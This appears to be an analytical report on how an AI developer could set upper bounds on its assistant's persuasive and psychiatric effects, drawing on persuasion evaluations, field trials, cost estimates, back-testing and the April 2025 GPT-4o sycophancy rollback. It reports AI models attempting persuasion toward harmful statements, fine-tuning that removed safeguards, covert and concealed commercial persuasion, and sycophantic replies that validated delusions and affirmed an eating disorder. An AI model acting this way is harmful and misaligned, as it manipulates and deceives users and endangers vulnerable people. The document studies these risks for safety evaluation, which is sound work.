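When a company replays a real user's old messages to a new model, the user cannot react to the new model's replies. If the new model questions a delusion at the start, a live user might calm down, argue or leave, but the replayed messages continue as if the model had encouraged the delusion. *TurnFlow* (2026) reports that reusing the user's side of another model's conversations changed scores substantially, raising some and lowering others. The company could use simulated users as well as replays, since simulated users can react to its assistant and replayed messages come from real people.

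Google DeepMind researchers found more manipulative cues in synthetic dialogues than in real ones. An estimate based on those simulations would be too high, which is the safer direction for an upper bound. But the company cannot assume every simulation overestimates, because models looked safer in DelusionEval's short extracts than they were in longer ones. It needs to compare simulations with real conversations for each behaviour it wants to bound.

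### Testing whether a model attempts harmful persuasion

A simulated user is good enough for some questions because the answers depend little on how the user reacts. In *It's the Thought that Counts*, Kowal, Timm and colleagues (2025) at the research organisation FAR.AI developed the Attempt to Persuade Eval. They instruct a model to persuade a simulated user, who initially disagrees, of one of 600 statements, which range from harmless opinions about cake to calls for kidnapping. A third language model judges whether each message attempts to persuade, whether or not it succeeds.

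Results have varied widely between models. Kowal, Timm and colleagues (2026) found in *Revisiting Frontier LLMs' Attempts to Persuade on Extreme Topics* that GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.5 almost never tried to persuade users of the most harmful statements. Gemini 3 Pro almost always tried, although the older Gemini 2.5 Pro had tried in only 35% of cases. Removing two sentences from the instructions lowered Gemini 3 Pro's rate to 75%, and letting it reason longer before replying lowered it to about 25%. A developer that wants an upper bound should report the highest rate across such settings.

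Even if a model refused all 100 statements in the test's most harmful category, by the rule of three it could still attempt persuasion on up to 3% of similar statements. That calculation assumes that nobody tampers with the model. *Frontier LLMs Attempt to Persuade into Harmful Topics* (2025) describes further training that removed GPT-4o's safeguards. The ordinary version had refused 10 to 40% of the most harmful requests, and the altered one refused almost none.

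Shanghai AI Lab's *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025) measures persuasion using a simulated voter. One language model played the voter, and other models tried to change its vote. Nearly all the persuading models succeeded more than half the time. The report places most models in a "yellow zone" for persuasion, which means that developers should strengthen safeguards and control the models' release.

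This success rate depends heavily on how easily the simulated voter gives in. If it accepts 60% of all arguments, good or bad, even a poor persuader will score 60%. If it rarely gives in, the same persuader could look harmless. The rate could help the company compare two versions of its assistant, but neither result would set an upper bound on the assistant's effect on people. Kowal and colleagues count attempts to persuade partly because they doubt that simulated users can reproduce human susceptibility.

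### Predicting the results of experiments on people

Language models can be much better at predicting averages than at reproducing a particular conversation. *Predicting Results of Social Science Experiments Using Large Language Models* (Hewitt, Ashokkumar and colleagues, 2024) used GPT-4 to simulate how Americans would respond in 70 survey experiments, which had measured 476 effects on about 105,000 people. The predicted and actual effects had a correlation of 0.85, and it was just as high for unpublished studies, which GPT-4 could not have seen in training.

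A high correlation means the model puts effects in roughly the right order, but the predicted sizes can still be wrong, and GPT-4 tended to overestimate them. An analyst can correct for this by fitting a line to past results, then calculate a margin for the remaining error. Suppose the actual effects in such experiments have a standard deviation of 4 points. With a correlation of 0.85, the errors left after the correction have a standard deviation of 4 × √(1 − 0.85²), or 2.1 points. If the corrected prediction for a new message is 6 points, the one-sided 95% upper bound is 6 + 1.645 × 2.1, or about 9.5 points.

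This bound holds only if the new experiment resembles the old ones. The company's claim concerns half an hour of conversation with a system that adapts to each person, whereas most survey experiments present a short text or question. A model whose predictions are based on short texts could miss the extra effect of conversation, as the supposed ceiling on written messages did.

Simulated people also tend to be too alike. In *Synthetic Replacements for Human Survey Data?*, Bisbee, Clinton and colleagues (2024) had ChatGPT answer questions from a large American election survey in the role of different respondents. Its answers were close to the real ones on average but varied less, and the same instructions gave different results three months later. A simulation with too little variation can badly underestimate rare harm. If real reactions to a conversation follow a bell curve with a standard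 deviation of 10 points, about 1 person in 740 will move at least 30 points more than average. If the simulated reactions have a standard deviation of 7, only about 1 in 110,000 will.

The company cannot check predictions of psychiatric harm this way, because nobody has run the experiments whose results a model would have to predict.

### Searching a model of people for strong stimuli

Researchers can also train a program to predict what people will see or choose, use it to find inputs with an unusually large predicted effect, and then test those inputs on people. Dezfouli, Nock and Dayan (2020) did this in *Adversarial vulnerabilities of human decision-making*. In one experiment, people repeatedly chose between two options, each of which sometimes gave a reward. The researchers trained a neural network on earlier players' choices, then trained a second program to steer that network towards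 one option by controlling when each option gave a reward.

Both options had to offer the same total number of rewards, but real players chose the target option about 70% of the time, compared with the 50% expected if the rewards had favoured neither. In another experiment, people had to press a button for one symbol and hold back for another. Ordering the symbols to exploit the learned patterns increased mistakes by nearly a quarter. These were small effects on simple tasks, but the program produced them without using any language.

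In *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception* (2023), Veerabadran and colleagues instead used image-recognition models to find tiny changes to photographs that made the models mistake one object for another. They then showed people two altered versions of the same photograph and asked, for example, which looked more like a cat. People chose the version altered towards "cat" slightly but reliably more than half the time, even when no pixel had changed by more than 2 levels on a scale from 0 to 255. A weakness found in a machine can therefore carry over to people, though the effect on them is much smaller.

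The reward model that Hackenburg and colleagues used to choose persuasive replies works on the same principle. Searches of this kind tend to find inputs whose effects are overestimated as well as inputs that really are powerful, so researchers have to measure the effect on new people before claiming it.

Once they have done so, the result is a lower bound on the largest possible effect. If one message moves people by 16 points, the strongest possible message must move them by at least 16, however the researchers found the first one. The most persuasive conversations that Hackenburg and colleagues tested moved people by 15.9 points, with a standard error of about 1.1. Allowing for sampling error, the largest possible average effect on those people was therefore at least 14 points.

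A search that finds no strong stimulus does not give an upper bound. There may be no such stimulus, but the model of people may also be wrong about one that exists, or the search may have missed it. Even in the two-option game, there are about 6 × 10⁴⁶ ways to arrange the rewards if each option must give a reward in 25 of 100 rounds. Conversations have far more possibilities, and nobody has a theory that would let researchers rule out most of them without searching through them.

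Testing a random sample of messages helps only a little. If the company tried 3,000 randomly chosen messages and none had a large effect, the rule of three would imply that at most 1 in 1,000 messages from the same source would have one. But a client who wants the strongest possible effect would search for those rare messages.

The company can judge how much to trust a search that finds nothing by checking whether the same method rediscovers effects that researchers already know about. For example, if a search for video clips that provoke seizures did not find red and blue light flashing 12 times a second, its failure to find other dangerous clips would not be evidence that none exist.

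## From a trial result to an effect on a population

A trial shows how far a conversation moves the people who took part in it. To estimate the effect on a whole country, or on 100 million users, an analyst has to add several things that the trial left out:

population effect = people reached × effect once reached × share that lasts − effect of rival messages

Suppose a trial measures only one thing, a rise of 10 percentage points in support for a policy after people talk with a chatbot. The effect on a population also depends on how many people have the conversation, how much of the effect lasts, and what the other side gains. If a campaign gets 2% of a country's 50 million voters to talk with the chatbot, and 40% of the effect remains on polling day, the campaign gains 50 million × 0.02 × 0.10 × 0.40 = 40,000 supporters. If the other side gains 25,000 in the same way, the net effect is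 15,000.

Analysts often lack separate measurements of each factor, so they multiply the trial effect by a single fraction, called a deflator, to estimate the effect in ordinary life. A deflator may already account for inattention, fading and rival messages. Adjusting for them again counts them twice and makes the estimate too low, so the real effect could exceed what was meant to be an upper bound.

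### Receiving a message and accepting it

In 1992 the political scientist John Zaller divided persuasion into two steps. A person first receives a message, by coming across it and paying attention, and can then accept or reject it. Chen and colleagues base their framework on this division because nearly all trials of AI persuasion measure only acceptance. Simon calls persuasiveness the "easy" part, and considers it harder to get someone's attention and harder still to shift a view they already hold.

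Campaigns that invite strangers to talk with a chatbot reach very few of them. CBS News' *Campaign texts, now powered by AI* gives figures from the 2026 American midterm elections, supplied by a congressional candidate's campaign and a political firm. Chen and colleagues tried advertising through Meta, Facebook's parent company, in early 2025.

| Invitation | Contacts | Conversations | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
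| Texts from one candidate's campaign | 23,000 texts | About 400 | 1.7% |
| Texts from the firm Vector Political | Over 3 million texts | Over 35,000 | 1.2% |
| Meta advertisement, no payment | 14,523 accounts | 55 | 0.4% |
| Meta advertisement offering $1 | 8,253 users | 102 | 1.2% |

The firm may have texted some voters more than once, so the share of people who replied could be higher than 1.2%. The firm told CBS News that 10 to 20% of those who reply stay in the conversation for at least an hour, much longer than any of the persuasion trials lasted.

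People who already use an assistant don't need an invitation to talk to it. *What does ChatGPT say about the election?* (CITP Blog, 2026) reports that between 8% and 40% of American adults have used AI for election information, depending on how the survey question is worded. For a developer with 100 million users, that would be 8 to 40 million people. The post also describes a test in which 160 ChatGPT users asked their own accounts election questions just before the midterms. When the chatbot could use its memory of earlier conversations, its answers moved 0.10 standard deviations towards the user's own party. A slant of this kind could harden opinions on both sides while barely changing the balance between them.

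Multiplying a trial's average effect by the share of people reached can also mislead, because the people who receive a message may not be the ones who accept it most readily. Zaller argued that people who follow politics closely receive the most messages but resist more of them, since they know enough to notice when a message conflicts with their views. Suppose 10% of voters agree to talk with a chatbot that moved trial participants by an average of 10 points. Multiplying gives an average shift of 1 point across all voters. The actual shift would be 0.4 points if those who agree are politically committed and move by only 4 points, or 1.5 points if they are unusually trusting and move by 15. Chen and colleagues compared transcripts and found that paid survey participants were more willing to engage with the chatbot than people who came through Meta.

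### The cost of persuading one voter

Chen and colleagues combined the two steps by asking what a campaign would have to pay for each additional supporter. They began with two experiments on 10,417 people. The first, on college tuition for undocumented immigrants, compared the chatbot with a three-minute video in which a teacher described students who could not afford college. The video raised the five-point index by 0.349 immediately and by 0.196 after five weeks, and the chatbot's effects were almost the same.

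The second experiment used a newer model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and replaced the long video with real campaign advertisements of 30 to 60 seconds. It covered the minimum wage and transgender people's use of restrooms as well as tuition. The chatbot raised support by 6 to 20 percentage points, depending on the issue, and the advertisements raised it by 10 to 19. Averaged over the three issues, the difference between the two was close to zero. The researchers measured these effects only once, straight after the conversation or video.

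They calculated costs from the effect on support for the tuition policy after five weeks, which they give as about 5 percentage points for both methods. Their appendix lists 6.9 points for the chatbot and 7.0 for the video, which would cut all the costs below by more than a quarter without changing the comparison. The calculation then treats the two methods differently.

For the video, they assumed that only 1% of the effect would persist outside the experiment, leaving 0.05 percentage points, or one additional supporter for every 2,000 viewers. Campaign practitioners told them that showing an unskippable YouTube advertisement 1,000 times cost about $50 in the 2024 election, so reaching 2,000 viewers would cost about $100.

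For the chatbot, they kept the whole 5 points, so a campaign needs 20 conversations for each supporter. The cost of a conversation depended on how they found people:

- The unpaid Meta advertisement cost $199.74 and produced 55 conversations. With 5 cents for running the model, each cost $3.68, or $74 per supporter.
- The paid version cost $264.35, including gift cards, for 102 conversations. Each cost $2.64, or $53 per supporter. In 59% of the chats that people opened, they wrote nothing at all, and these do not count among the 102.
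- On Prolific, a website where people take part in research for pay, a conversation cost $2.39, or $48 per supporter.

The published comparison is therefore $48 to $74 for AI against $100 for ordinary campaigning. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that they may have overstated the chatbot's effect by not deflating it. The table shows the comparison with the same deflator applied to both methods.

| Method | Cost per person reached | Cost per supporter, 100% of effect kept | 14% kept | 1% kept |
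|---|---|---|---|---|
| YouTube advertisement | $0.05 | $1 | $7 | $100 |
| Chatbot, Prolific | $2.39 | $48 | $341 | $4,780 |
| Chatbot, paid Meta advertisement | $2.64 | $53 | $377 | $5,280 |
| Chatbot, unpaid Meta advertisement | $3.68 | $74 | $526 | $7,360 |

Whatever deflator is used, if it is the same for both, the chatbot costs 48 to 74 times as much per supporter as the advertisement, because a conversation has the same effect as a showing but costs that many times as much. The chatbot is cheaper per supporter only if it keeps a far larger share of its effect than the advertisement does. Even if it kept all of its effect, it would cost more per supporter than an advertisement that kept more than about 2%.

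Unequal treatment can be defended, because someone who has chosen to talk with a chatbot and is typing replies is probably paying more attention than someone waiting for a YouTube video to start. Chen and colleagues also wanted to find out how bad the threat could be, and favouring the chatbot at every step suits that purpose. Their $48 to $74 is better read as a lower limit on the cost of AI persuasion by these methods in early 2025 than as a best estimate.

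The number of people who could be reached also limited the effect. Prolific had about 110,000 active American users, enough for 5,500 additional supporters if all of them took part. Showing the paid Meta advertisement to 130 million adults would have produced about 57,000 supporters. YouTube estimated that a month-long campaign could reach 42 million viewers, which gives 21,000 supporters with the 1% deflator and 294,000 with the 14% deflator.

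### Asking experts for a deflator

The 1% and the 14% come from a survey by Chen and colleagues, which 12 of the 17 invited academics and campaign practitioners answered. The researchers told them that a video about immigration had an effect of 16 percentage points in a survey experiment, and asked how much of that effect would remain in a real campaign one day after people saw the video as a YouTube advertisement. The median answer was 14% (2.2 points), and the answers ranged from 1% (0.16 points) to 60% (9.6 points).

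Chen and colleagues used the lowest answer, partly because campaign contact often has minimal effects and partly because experts tend to be overconfident about persuasion. In the study of 172 political messages, campaign professionals did barely better than chance at picking the effective ones. Someone who is bad at picking the better of two messages might still estimate a deflator reasonably well. But the 12 answers to the deflator question differed by a factor of 60, so at least one must have been far from the truth.

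Which deflator is cautious also depends on the analyst's aim. A low deflator is cautious for someone who wants to avoid exaggerating the effect of advertisements, but a company that wants an upper bound on its assistant's effect should start from the high end, 60%, and go lower only with good reason.

An analyst can do better than taking the median or an extreme by finding out which experts deserve trust. The mathematician Roger Cooke developed the best-known method for this, often called the classical model:

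1. Write about ten "seed" questions whose answers the analyst knows and the experts do not.
2. For every seed question, and for the real question, ask each expert for three numbers: a low value that the truth has a 5% chance of falling below, a median, and a high value that it has a 5% chance of exceeding.
3. Count how many true answers fall into each of the four intervals that these numbers create. For a well-calibrated expert, the long-run shares are 5%, 45%, 45% and 5%.
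4. Calculate a calibration score, which is the probability that a perfectly calibrated expert would do at least this badly by chance.
5. Calculate an information score, which is higher for narrower ranges.
6. Multiply the two scores to get each expert's weight, give no weight to experts whose calibration is below a cutoff, and average the remaining experts' probability distributions.

In step 4, the analyst calculates 2n × Σ sᵢ ln(sᵢ/pᵢ), where n is the number of seed questions, sᵢ is the share of true answers in interval i, and pᵢ is the share expected there. The analyst then compares the result with a chi-squared distribution with three degrees of freedom, which describes how large such mismatches become by chance.

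Suppose an expert is tested on ten questions, and the numbers of true answers that fall in the expert's four intervals are 1, 4, 4 and 1. The statistic is 0.9 and the calibration score is 0.83. A second expert gives ranges that are too narrow, so the numbers are 3, 2, 2 and 3. The statistic is then 15 and the calibration score is about 0.002. Even if the second expert's information score were three times as high as the first's, the first expert would have more than 100 times the second's weight.

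Chen and colleagues asked for a single best guess and had no seed questions, so nobody can apply the method to their survey. A company could repeat the survey with seed questions about campaigns that researchers have tested both in a survey experiment and in the field. This would give a distribution for the deflator, and its 95th percentile could serve as an upper bound. But the seed questions would still concern advertisements and doorstep visits, and an expert who is well calibrated on those may be badly wrong about an assistant that people use every day.

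### Eight weeks of covert argument

An eight-week field experiment with 3,160 participants, reported in November 2026, measured what the experts had only given opinions about. Covert argument by an AI moved attitudes by 0.034 standard deviations, about 9% of the 0.36 from a single overt conversation.

That is fairly close to the experts' median of 14%, but the comparison is loose. The experts estimated how much of one video's effect in a survey would remain in real life, and they were considering a single showing and the day after it. The field experiment ran for eight weeks and compared two ways of persuading people. The covert one may have been weaker because its arguments were milder or came up less often. The experts' answers also ranged from 1% to 60%, so almost any result would have fallen within that range.

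Concealment alone probably does not explain why the covert effect was so small. In *Just the Facts* (2026), telling people beforehand that an AI would try to change their minds did not detectably weaken its effect on their conspiracy beliefs. *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026), a trial with 1,500 British adults, found that disclosing the intent to persuade did reduce persuasion. Neither trial gives evidence that disclosure makes persuasion more effective, so the same arguments should, if anything, work better when people do not know their purpose. In the first experiment by Chen and colleagues, a chatbot that claimed to be a human teacher called Nicole was as persuasive as one that identified itself as an AI.

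Covert influence can also be large when people have little at stake. In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (2026), 2,012 frequent readers of e-books browsed a real catalogue and chose one book to keep. When an AI actively promoted the sponsored titles, 61.2% of people chose one, well above the share when the titles were only displayed. Only 17.9% noticed any persuasion, falling to 9.5% when the AI was told to conceal its intent. Most people have no settled view about which unfamiliar book to read, while their political attitudes rest on years of experience. A company therefore cannot use 0.034 standard deviations as a bound on covert influence over purchases, or over political questions that its users have never considered.

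### How much of an effect lasts

Several of the conversation trials contacted their participants again.

| Trial and outcome | Time since conversation | Effect at first | Effect later | Share remaining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Levers* experiments, GPT-4o | 1 month | – | – | 36–42% |
| Chen and colleagues, immigration index | 5 weeks | 0.363 | 0.206 | 57% |
| Chen and colleagues, tuition policy (appendix) | 5 weeks | 15.5 | 6.9 | 45% |
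| Contests with experts, AI | 5–10 months | 12.9 | 1.9 | 14% |
| Contests with experts, human persuaders | 5–10 months | 7.3 | 0.4 | 5% |

David Rand, a senior author of the British and American studies, gave similar figures to AFP. In Vanguard's *AI chatbots can influence voters* (2025), he says that about half of the effect remained after a month in Britain and a third in the United States.

The contests with experts have by far the longest follow-up. Hackenburg and colleagues surveyed 2,782 of their participants again, most of them about ten months after the conversation. The 95% interval for the AI's remaining effect runs from 0.4 to 3.3 points, or 3% to 26% of the original effect. They had not preregistered this follow-up, so it is somewhat weaker evidence than the contests themselves. The effect on donations seems to have faded sooner. When participants received another £1 about four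 and a half months later, the earlier conversation had no detectable effect on how much they donated.

These results suggest that the effect fades quickly at first and then more slowly. If 40% remained after one month and the effect kept shrinking at that rate, only 0.01% would remain after ten months. An effect of 12.9 points would have shrunk to about a thousandth of a point instead of 1.9. Projecting forward from a one-month follow-up at a constant rate can therefore set a long-term bound far too low. It is safer to use the share measured at the longest available follow-up shorter than the period in the claim. For the company's one-month belief claim, that means assuming that nearly the whole immediate effect remains, unless the company runs its own one-month follow-up.

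Fading matters less when a persuader can talk to the same person again. If effects accumulate as in the attachment example, and each monthly conversation adds 10 points and 40% of the effect lasts from one month to the next, the total would build up to about 17 points. Political conversations may not add up this way, because people may have heard all the good arguments after the first one.

### Rival messages

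The effect of rival messages, the last term in the chain, is the hardest to measure. The follow-up surveys already reflect some of this effect, because participants kept reading news and talking to friends between the trial and the follow-up months later. Subtracting the full effect from the faded follow-up result would count part of it twice.

AI may also displace other messages, and Hackenburg and colleagues point out that the net effect of AI persuasion depends on what it displaces. If half an hour with a chatbot shifts opinion by 2 points and replaces an advertisement for the same side that would have shifted it by 0.5, the net gain is 1.5 points. If it replaces an equally effective advertisement for the other side, the net gain is 2.5 points, which is more than the trial measured.

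An upper bound should normally set the rival term to zero. Rivals respond to a public campaign because they can see it, but they have no reason to respond to covert argument in millions of private conversations. They may also lack access to an equally persuasive model, and Hackenburg and colleagues warn that the companies supplying the models could favor one side by deciding which positions their models will argue for.

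### The estimate for 100 million users

To compare a weak influence on all its users with a strong influence on a few, the company first has to convert points on an attitude scale into numbers of people. In Rand's figures, each point corresponds to roughly 1 person in 100 switching their voting intention. A shift of almost 4 points in the United States went with about 1 person in 25 switching, and a shift of up to 10 points in Canada and Poland went with about 1 in 10.

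The invented trial has a standard deviation of 25 points, so the covert effect of 0.034 standard deviations is 0.85 points, or about 1. Across 100 million users, 1 point is a net shift of 1 million people towards the position. For example, 3 million might move towards it while 2 million move away.

The 1-point estimate is very uncertain. If half of the 3,160 participants encountered covert argument and half did not, the standard error is √(2/1,580), or 0.036 standard deviations. The 95% interval then runs from −0.9 to 2.6 points, and the one-sided upper bound is 2.3 points, or 2.3 million people. Adjusting for participants' earlier answers, using the same correlation of 0.8 as before, would reduce the upper bound to 1.7 points. Either way, the data are compatible with no effect. These margins account only for chance, and a different model or a less familiar topic could produce a larger effect.

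For overt conversations, the company can assume an effect of 21 points, which is the effect projected for an assistant with much more computing power and the largest observed gain from persuasion training. If 1% of users, or 1 million people, have such a conversation, a 21-point shift among them is a net change of 210,000 people.

| | Covert argument with all users | Overt conversation with 1% of users |
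|---|---|---|
| People reached | 100 million | 1 million |
| Effect | 1 point | 21 points |
| Net number who change sides | 1 million | 210,000 |
| Still changed after about ten months, if 14% lasts | Unknown | 29,000 |

The weak influence changes nearly five times as many minds as the strong one. The two would change the same number if 4.8% of users had an overt conversation. The company's belief claim covers only overt influence, so an assistant that met it could still have a larger effect on the population through a slight slant in everyday answers. A client who rents the assistant could not introduce such a slant, because that requires control over the default behaviour that all users get. The company would therefore need a separate bound on the effect of a slant, and a way to check that nobody, including its own staff, has introduced one.

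Reach is the most uncertain factor for overt persuasion. The 1% figure is similar to the response to campaign texts. If the assistant instead argued openly with everyone who asked it about an election, it would reach 8 to 40 million users, and a 21-point effect would change the minds of 1.7 to 8.4 million. This result varies fivefold depending on which of two survey questions about AI use is used to estimate reach, whereas the AI that beat the best human debaters was less than twice as persuasive as they were.

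If the company multiplies 95% upper bounds for reach, the effect and the share that lasts, the product is guaranteed to hold with only 85% confidence, because each bound has up to a 5% chance of being too low. To guarantee 95%, each bound has to hold with about 98.3% confidence, which means setting it 2.13 standard errors above the best estimate instead of 1.645. However, no sample of users provides a standard error for reach, because reach depends on what a client or a developer decides to do after release.

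## Checking a bound against later outcomes

Some of the numbers behind a bound, such as how many people a persuader reaches, become known only after release. The company can then back-test the bound by comparing it with what happened. It takes a long series of back-tests to show whether the company's 95% bounds hold at least about 95% of the time, because a single back-test shows only whether one bound held.

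### How a back-test works

1. Before release, write down the bound with all six elements of the claim, and give a dated copy to someone outside the company.
2. Name the data that would break the bound, and say who will collect them and when. For the belief claim, this could be a new trial of the released assistant. For the psychiatric claim, it could be a count of emergency episodes among users and a similar group of non-users.
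3. Collect the data on the planned date, whether or not anyone has complained.
4. Publish the result, including any failure.
5. After many bounds, compare the share that failed with 5%.

The later measurement has to be more precise than the first. If the bound is 5.8 points and a follow-up trial finds 6.2 with a standard error of 1.1, chance could easily explain the difference.

Step 5 needs a long record. Suppose the company sets 20 bounds, each with a 5% chance of failing. The chance of four or more failures would be only 1.6%, so that many would be good evidence that the company sets its bounds too low. But if the true failure rate were 15%, the company would still see three or fewer failures about 65% of the time. With 100 bounds, it could use ten failures as the warning sign and would detect a 15% failure rate about 94% of the time. These figures assume that the bounds fail independently,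 but bounds that use the same deflator could fail together.

No developer is known to have published a record comparing its bounds on psychological effects with later outcomes. Some bounds have clearly failed, such as the supposed 12-point ceiling on the effect of written messages, but nobody can calculate a failure rate from examples that became known because they failed.

Forecasts without numbers are even harder to score. According to Chow (2024), in *AI's Underwhelming Impact on the 2024 Elections*, both sceptics and experts had declared 2024 the year of the "AI election", but AI's impact was modest. A forecast about psychosis did better. In 2023 Østergaard, the psychiatrist who later led the Danish study of hospital records, warned that chatbots could push vulnerable users into psychosis. Dolan (2025), in *ChatGPT psychosis?*, calls the warning "uncomfortably prescient", but it gave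 no rate, so almost any number of cases would seem to confirm it. Information for Practice's *'ChatGPT Psychosis'* (2025) quotes a *New York Times* count of nearly 50 mental health crises during ChatGPT conversations, including three deaths. Among 800 million users, that is less than 0.01 per 100,000. This is far below the company's limit of one per 100,000, but it doesn't show that the limit held, because reporters find only some of the cases.

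### Agreement between methods that share an assumption

The back-test is still needed when several methods agree, because they could share a mistake. For example, if paying participants makes them more attentive, every trial that pays them will overstate the effect in everyday use.

Suppose five methods give an average effect of 10 points, and each has an independent error with a standard deviation of 2 points. Averaging reduces this error to 2/√5, or 0.9 points, which gives an upper bound of about 11.5. Now suppose all five also share an error with a standard deviation of 3 points. Averaging does not reduce the shared error, so the total is √(0.9² + 3²), or 3.1 points, and the bound should be about 15. Comparing the five results can't reveal the shared error, because it moves them all in the same direction. To detect it, the company needs an outcome that does not depend on the assumption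 behind the error, such as what users do after release.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI had several encouraging test results before it released an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, in April 2025. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains what went wrong. During training, several reward signals score the model's replies, and the model becomes more likely to write replies that score highly. The update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, along with changes to memory and newer data. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI's early assessment was that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

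| Check before release | What it covered | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Automated evaluations | Maths, coding, chat quality and personality | Generally good |
| Safety evaluations | Mostly harm by malicious users, plus replies on topics such as suicide and health | Did not block the release |
| Hands-on testing by staff | How the model felt to use | Some testers said it "felt" slightly off |
| Trial with a small number of users | Ratings, preferences and usage | Users seemed to like it |

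None of these checks measured sycophancy. OpenAI was researching emotional reliance but had not made that research part of its release process. The staff testers did not name sycophancy either, and some were more concerned about tone and style. OpenAI relied on the favourable numbers over the testers' impressions, and later called this the wrong decision.

The rollout began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. According to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week. The new version validated users' doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. *The User Is Always… a Genius!* describes a user who pretended to have an eating disorder and asked for affirmations celebrating hunger and dizziness, which ChatGPT supplied. By Sunday, OpenAI could see that something was wrong, and it changed the model's hidden instructions that night.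 On Monday 28 April it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

Running the same test on more users would not have prevented this. If people prefer flattery, a trial with 100 times as many users measures that preference with a tenth of the sampling error, which makes the wrong decision look safer. OpenAI also said that it had relied too much on short-term feedback and had not fully considered how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time.

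Afterwards, OpenAI began adding sycophancy tests to its release process. It also committed to letting problems such as deception or an unsuitable personality block a release, even when the only evidence is a tester's impression and user trials look good. It planned an optional early testing phase for some releases and promised to explain the known limitations of even small updates.

A bound would have required OpenAI to decide beforehand how much sycophancy was too much. For example, it could have written down that the new version would endorse a harmful plan in at most 2% of 1,000 test messages. Testing that bound might have caught the problem before release.

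OpenAI could detect the change in the model's replies within days, but the effect on users' mental health was much harder to see. At background rates, about 1,400 to 3,200 of 500 million users would have a first episode of psychosis in any four days. Hospitals do not routinely record chatbot use, so even a doubling of that number could have gone unnoticed. Bergson and colleagues found that 24 of their 28 cases came after GPT-4o's first release in May 2024. That period covers 57% of the months they searched, so an even spread would have put 16 cases there. But chatbot use was growing and doctors were becoming more aware of it, so the excess may have had little to do with GPT-4o.

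### What the absence of visible persuasion shows

By contrast, nobody has seen AI change minds on a large scale. Tadepalli (2026), in *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, accepts that AI is more persuasive than experts in studies but finds no sign of this in elections or on social media. In the 2026 American midterms, campaigns spent at least $187 million on AI-generated advertisements, about 90% of it in support of Republicans, who lost heavily. He also points to OpenAI's first report on foreign influence operations that used its models. None of the five operations scored above 2 on a six-point scale of how far such campaigns spread, and many had ChatGPT write replies to their own posts.

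This evidence limits reach multiplied by effect, but we can infer much less from it about the effect on someone who is already listening. The influence operations mostly failed to find an audience. The advertisements found one, but many were absurd videos, and NHPR's *AI-generated political ads didn't sway voters but they're probably not going anywhere* (2026) quotes a viewer who remembered only that they looked fake. Neither resembles half an hour of conversation with an assistant that a person uses every day. Tadepalli argues that the obstacle in real life is getting people to listen, but the company's assistant already has the attention of 100 million people every week.

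Seeing no effect is strong evidence only against effects that people would probably have noticed. If a large effect would have been noticed 90% of the time, seeing none divides its odds by ten, but if a small effect would have been noticed 5% of the time, seeing none lowers its odds by only 5%. Some influence may also come to light later. In CNA's *Why AI ads and foreign meddling did not seem to sway*, Chong Ja Ian of the National University of Singapore notes that the targets of influence operations have reasons not to publicise them.

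Tadepalli's best numerical evidence comes from the polls. He argues that if AI messages had won votes for Republicans, the party should have done better than its polls, but the polls underestimated Democrats by about four points in key races. Suppose this is an error in the gap between the parties, and that such errors normally have a standard deviation of 3 points. The upper bound on a late swing to the Republicans is then −4 + 1.645 × 3, or about 1 point. If the standard deviation is 5 points, the bound rises to about 4.

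Even the lower figure covers only persuasion after the last polls. If a chatbot changed people's minds in June, they would tell pollsters their new preference in October and vote the same way in November, so the polls would show no error. The polls would also show no error if both parties gained equally from AI.

The number of votes that could change unnoticed follows from a simple formula. A voter who switches sides takes one vote from one party and gives it to the other, so

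change in the gap = 2 × share of voters reached × share of those who switch

In the voter experiments, about 1 person in 25 switched voting intention in the United States and 1 in 10 in Canada and Poland. Free Malaysia Today's *Studies show AI chatbots can influence voters* (2025) quotes Rand's caution that voting intentions are not votes. The table is based on the assumptions that intentions are votes and that everyone switches in the same direction.

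| Voters who have a persuasive conversation | Change in the gap if 1 in 25 switch | Change in the gap if 1 in 10 switch |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.08 points | 0.2 points |
| 10% | 0.8 points | 2 points |
| 40% | 3.2 points | 8 points |

Only the 8-point change would clearly stand out from polling errors of around four points. The others could decide a close race and go unrecognised. A slight covert slant, like the one in the eight-week field experiment, would be at least as hard to detect because its effect would build up gradually and the polls would shift with it.

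Researchers could detect much smaller effects by randomizing exposure. Suppose a campaign offers its chatbot in 200 randomly chosen precincts and withholds it in another 200. If the change in the gap between the parties has a standard deviation of 5 points across precincts, the standard error of the comparison is 5 × √(2/200), or 0.5 points. The experiment would have an 80% chance of detecting an effect of about 1.2 points, averaged over whole precincts, including everyone who ignored the offer.

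### What psychiatric records could hide

A similar calculation shows how many people could become ill without a visible rise in hospital or clinic figures. The power of a study is its chance of detecting an effect of a given size. If N people normally fall ill each year, and only chance varies, the smallest increase that a comparison of two years has an 80% chance of detecting is about

3.5/√N

as a share of N, using a one-sided 5% test.

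Several sources count cases of psychosis over time, though none was designed to study AI. Centre for Mental Health's *Early Intervention in Psychosis Services* (2026) reports that 3,216 people in England started early treatment in the three months to May 2026, a rate of about 12,900 a year. 2 Minute Medicine's *The incidence of psychotic disorders has increased in more recent birth cohorts* summarises a study of 12.2 million people in Ontario, Canada, from 1992 to 2023. *Diagnoses of Mental Health Disorders Among U.S. Active Component Service Members, 2021–2025* (2026), which covers the American armed forces, has the longest series since ChatGPT's launch in late 2022.

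| Records | Cases a year | Smallest rise detectable | Observed change |
|---|---|---|---|
| People starting early psychosis treatment in England | 12,900 | 3% | Referrals rose by 29% from April 2019 to April 2021 |
| Psychotic disorders in Ontario | 4,800 on average | 5% | The rate at ages 14–20 rose by 60% from 1997 to 2023 |
| Psychoses other than schizophrenia in US forces | 820 in 2022 | 12% | The rate fell by 21% from 2022 to 2025 |

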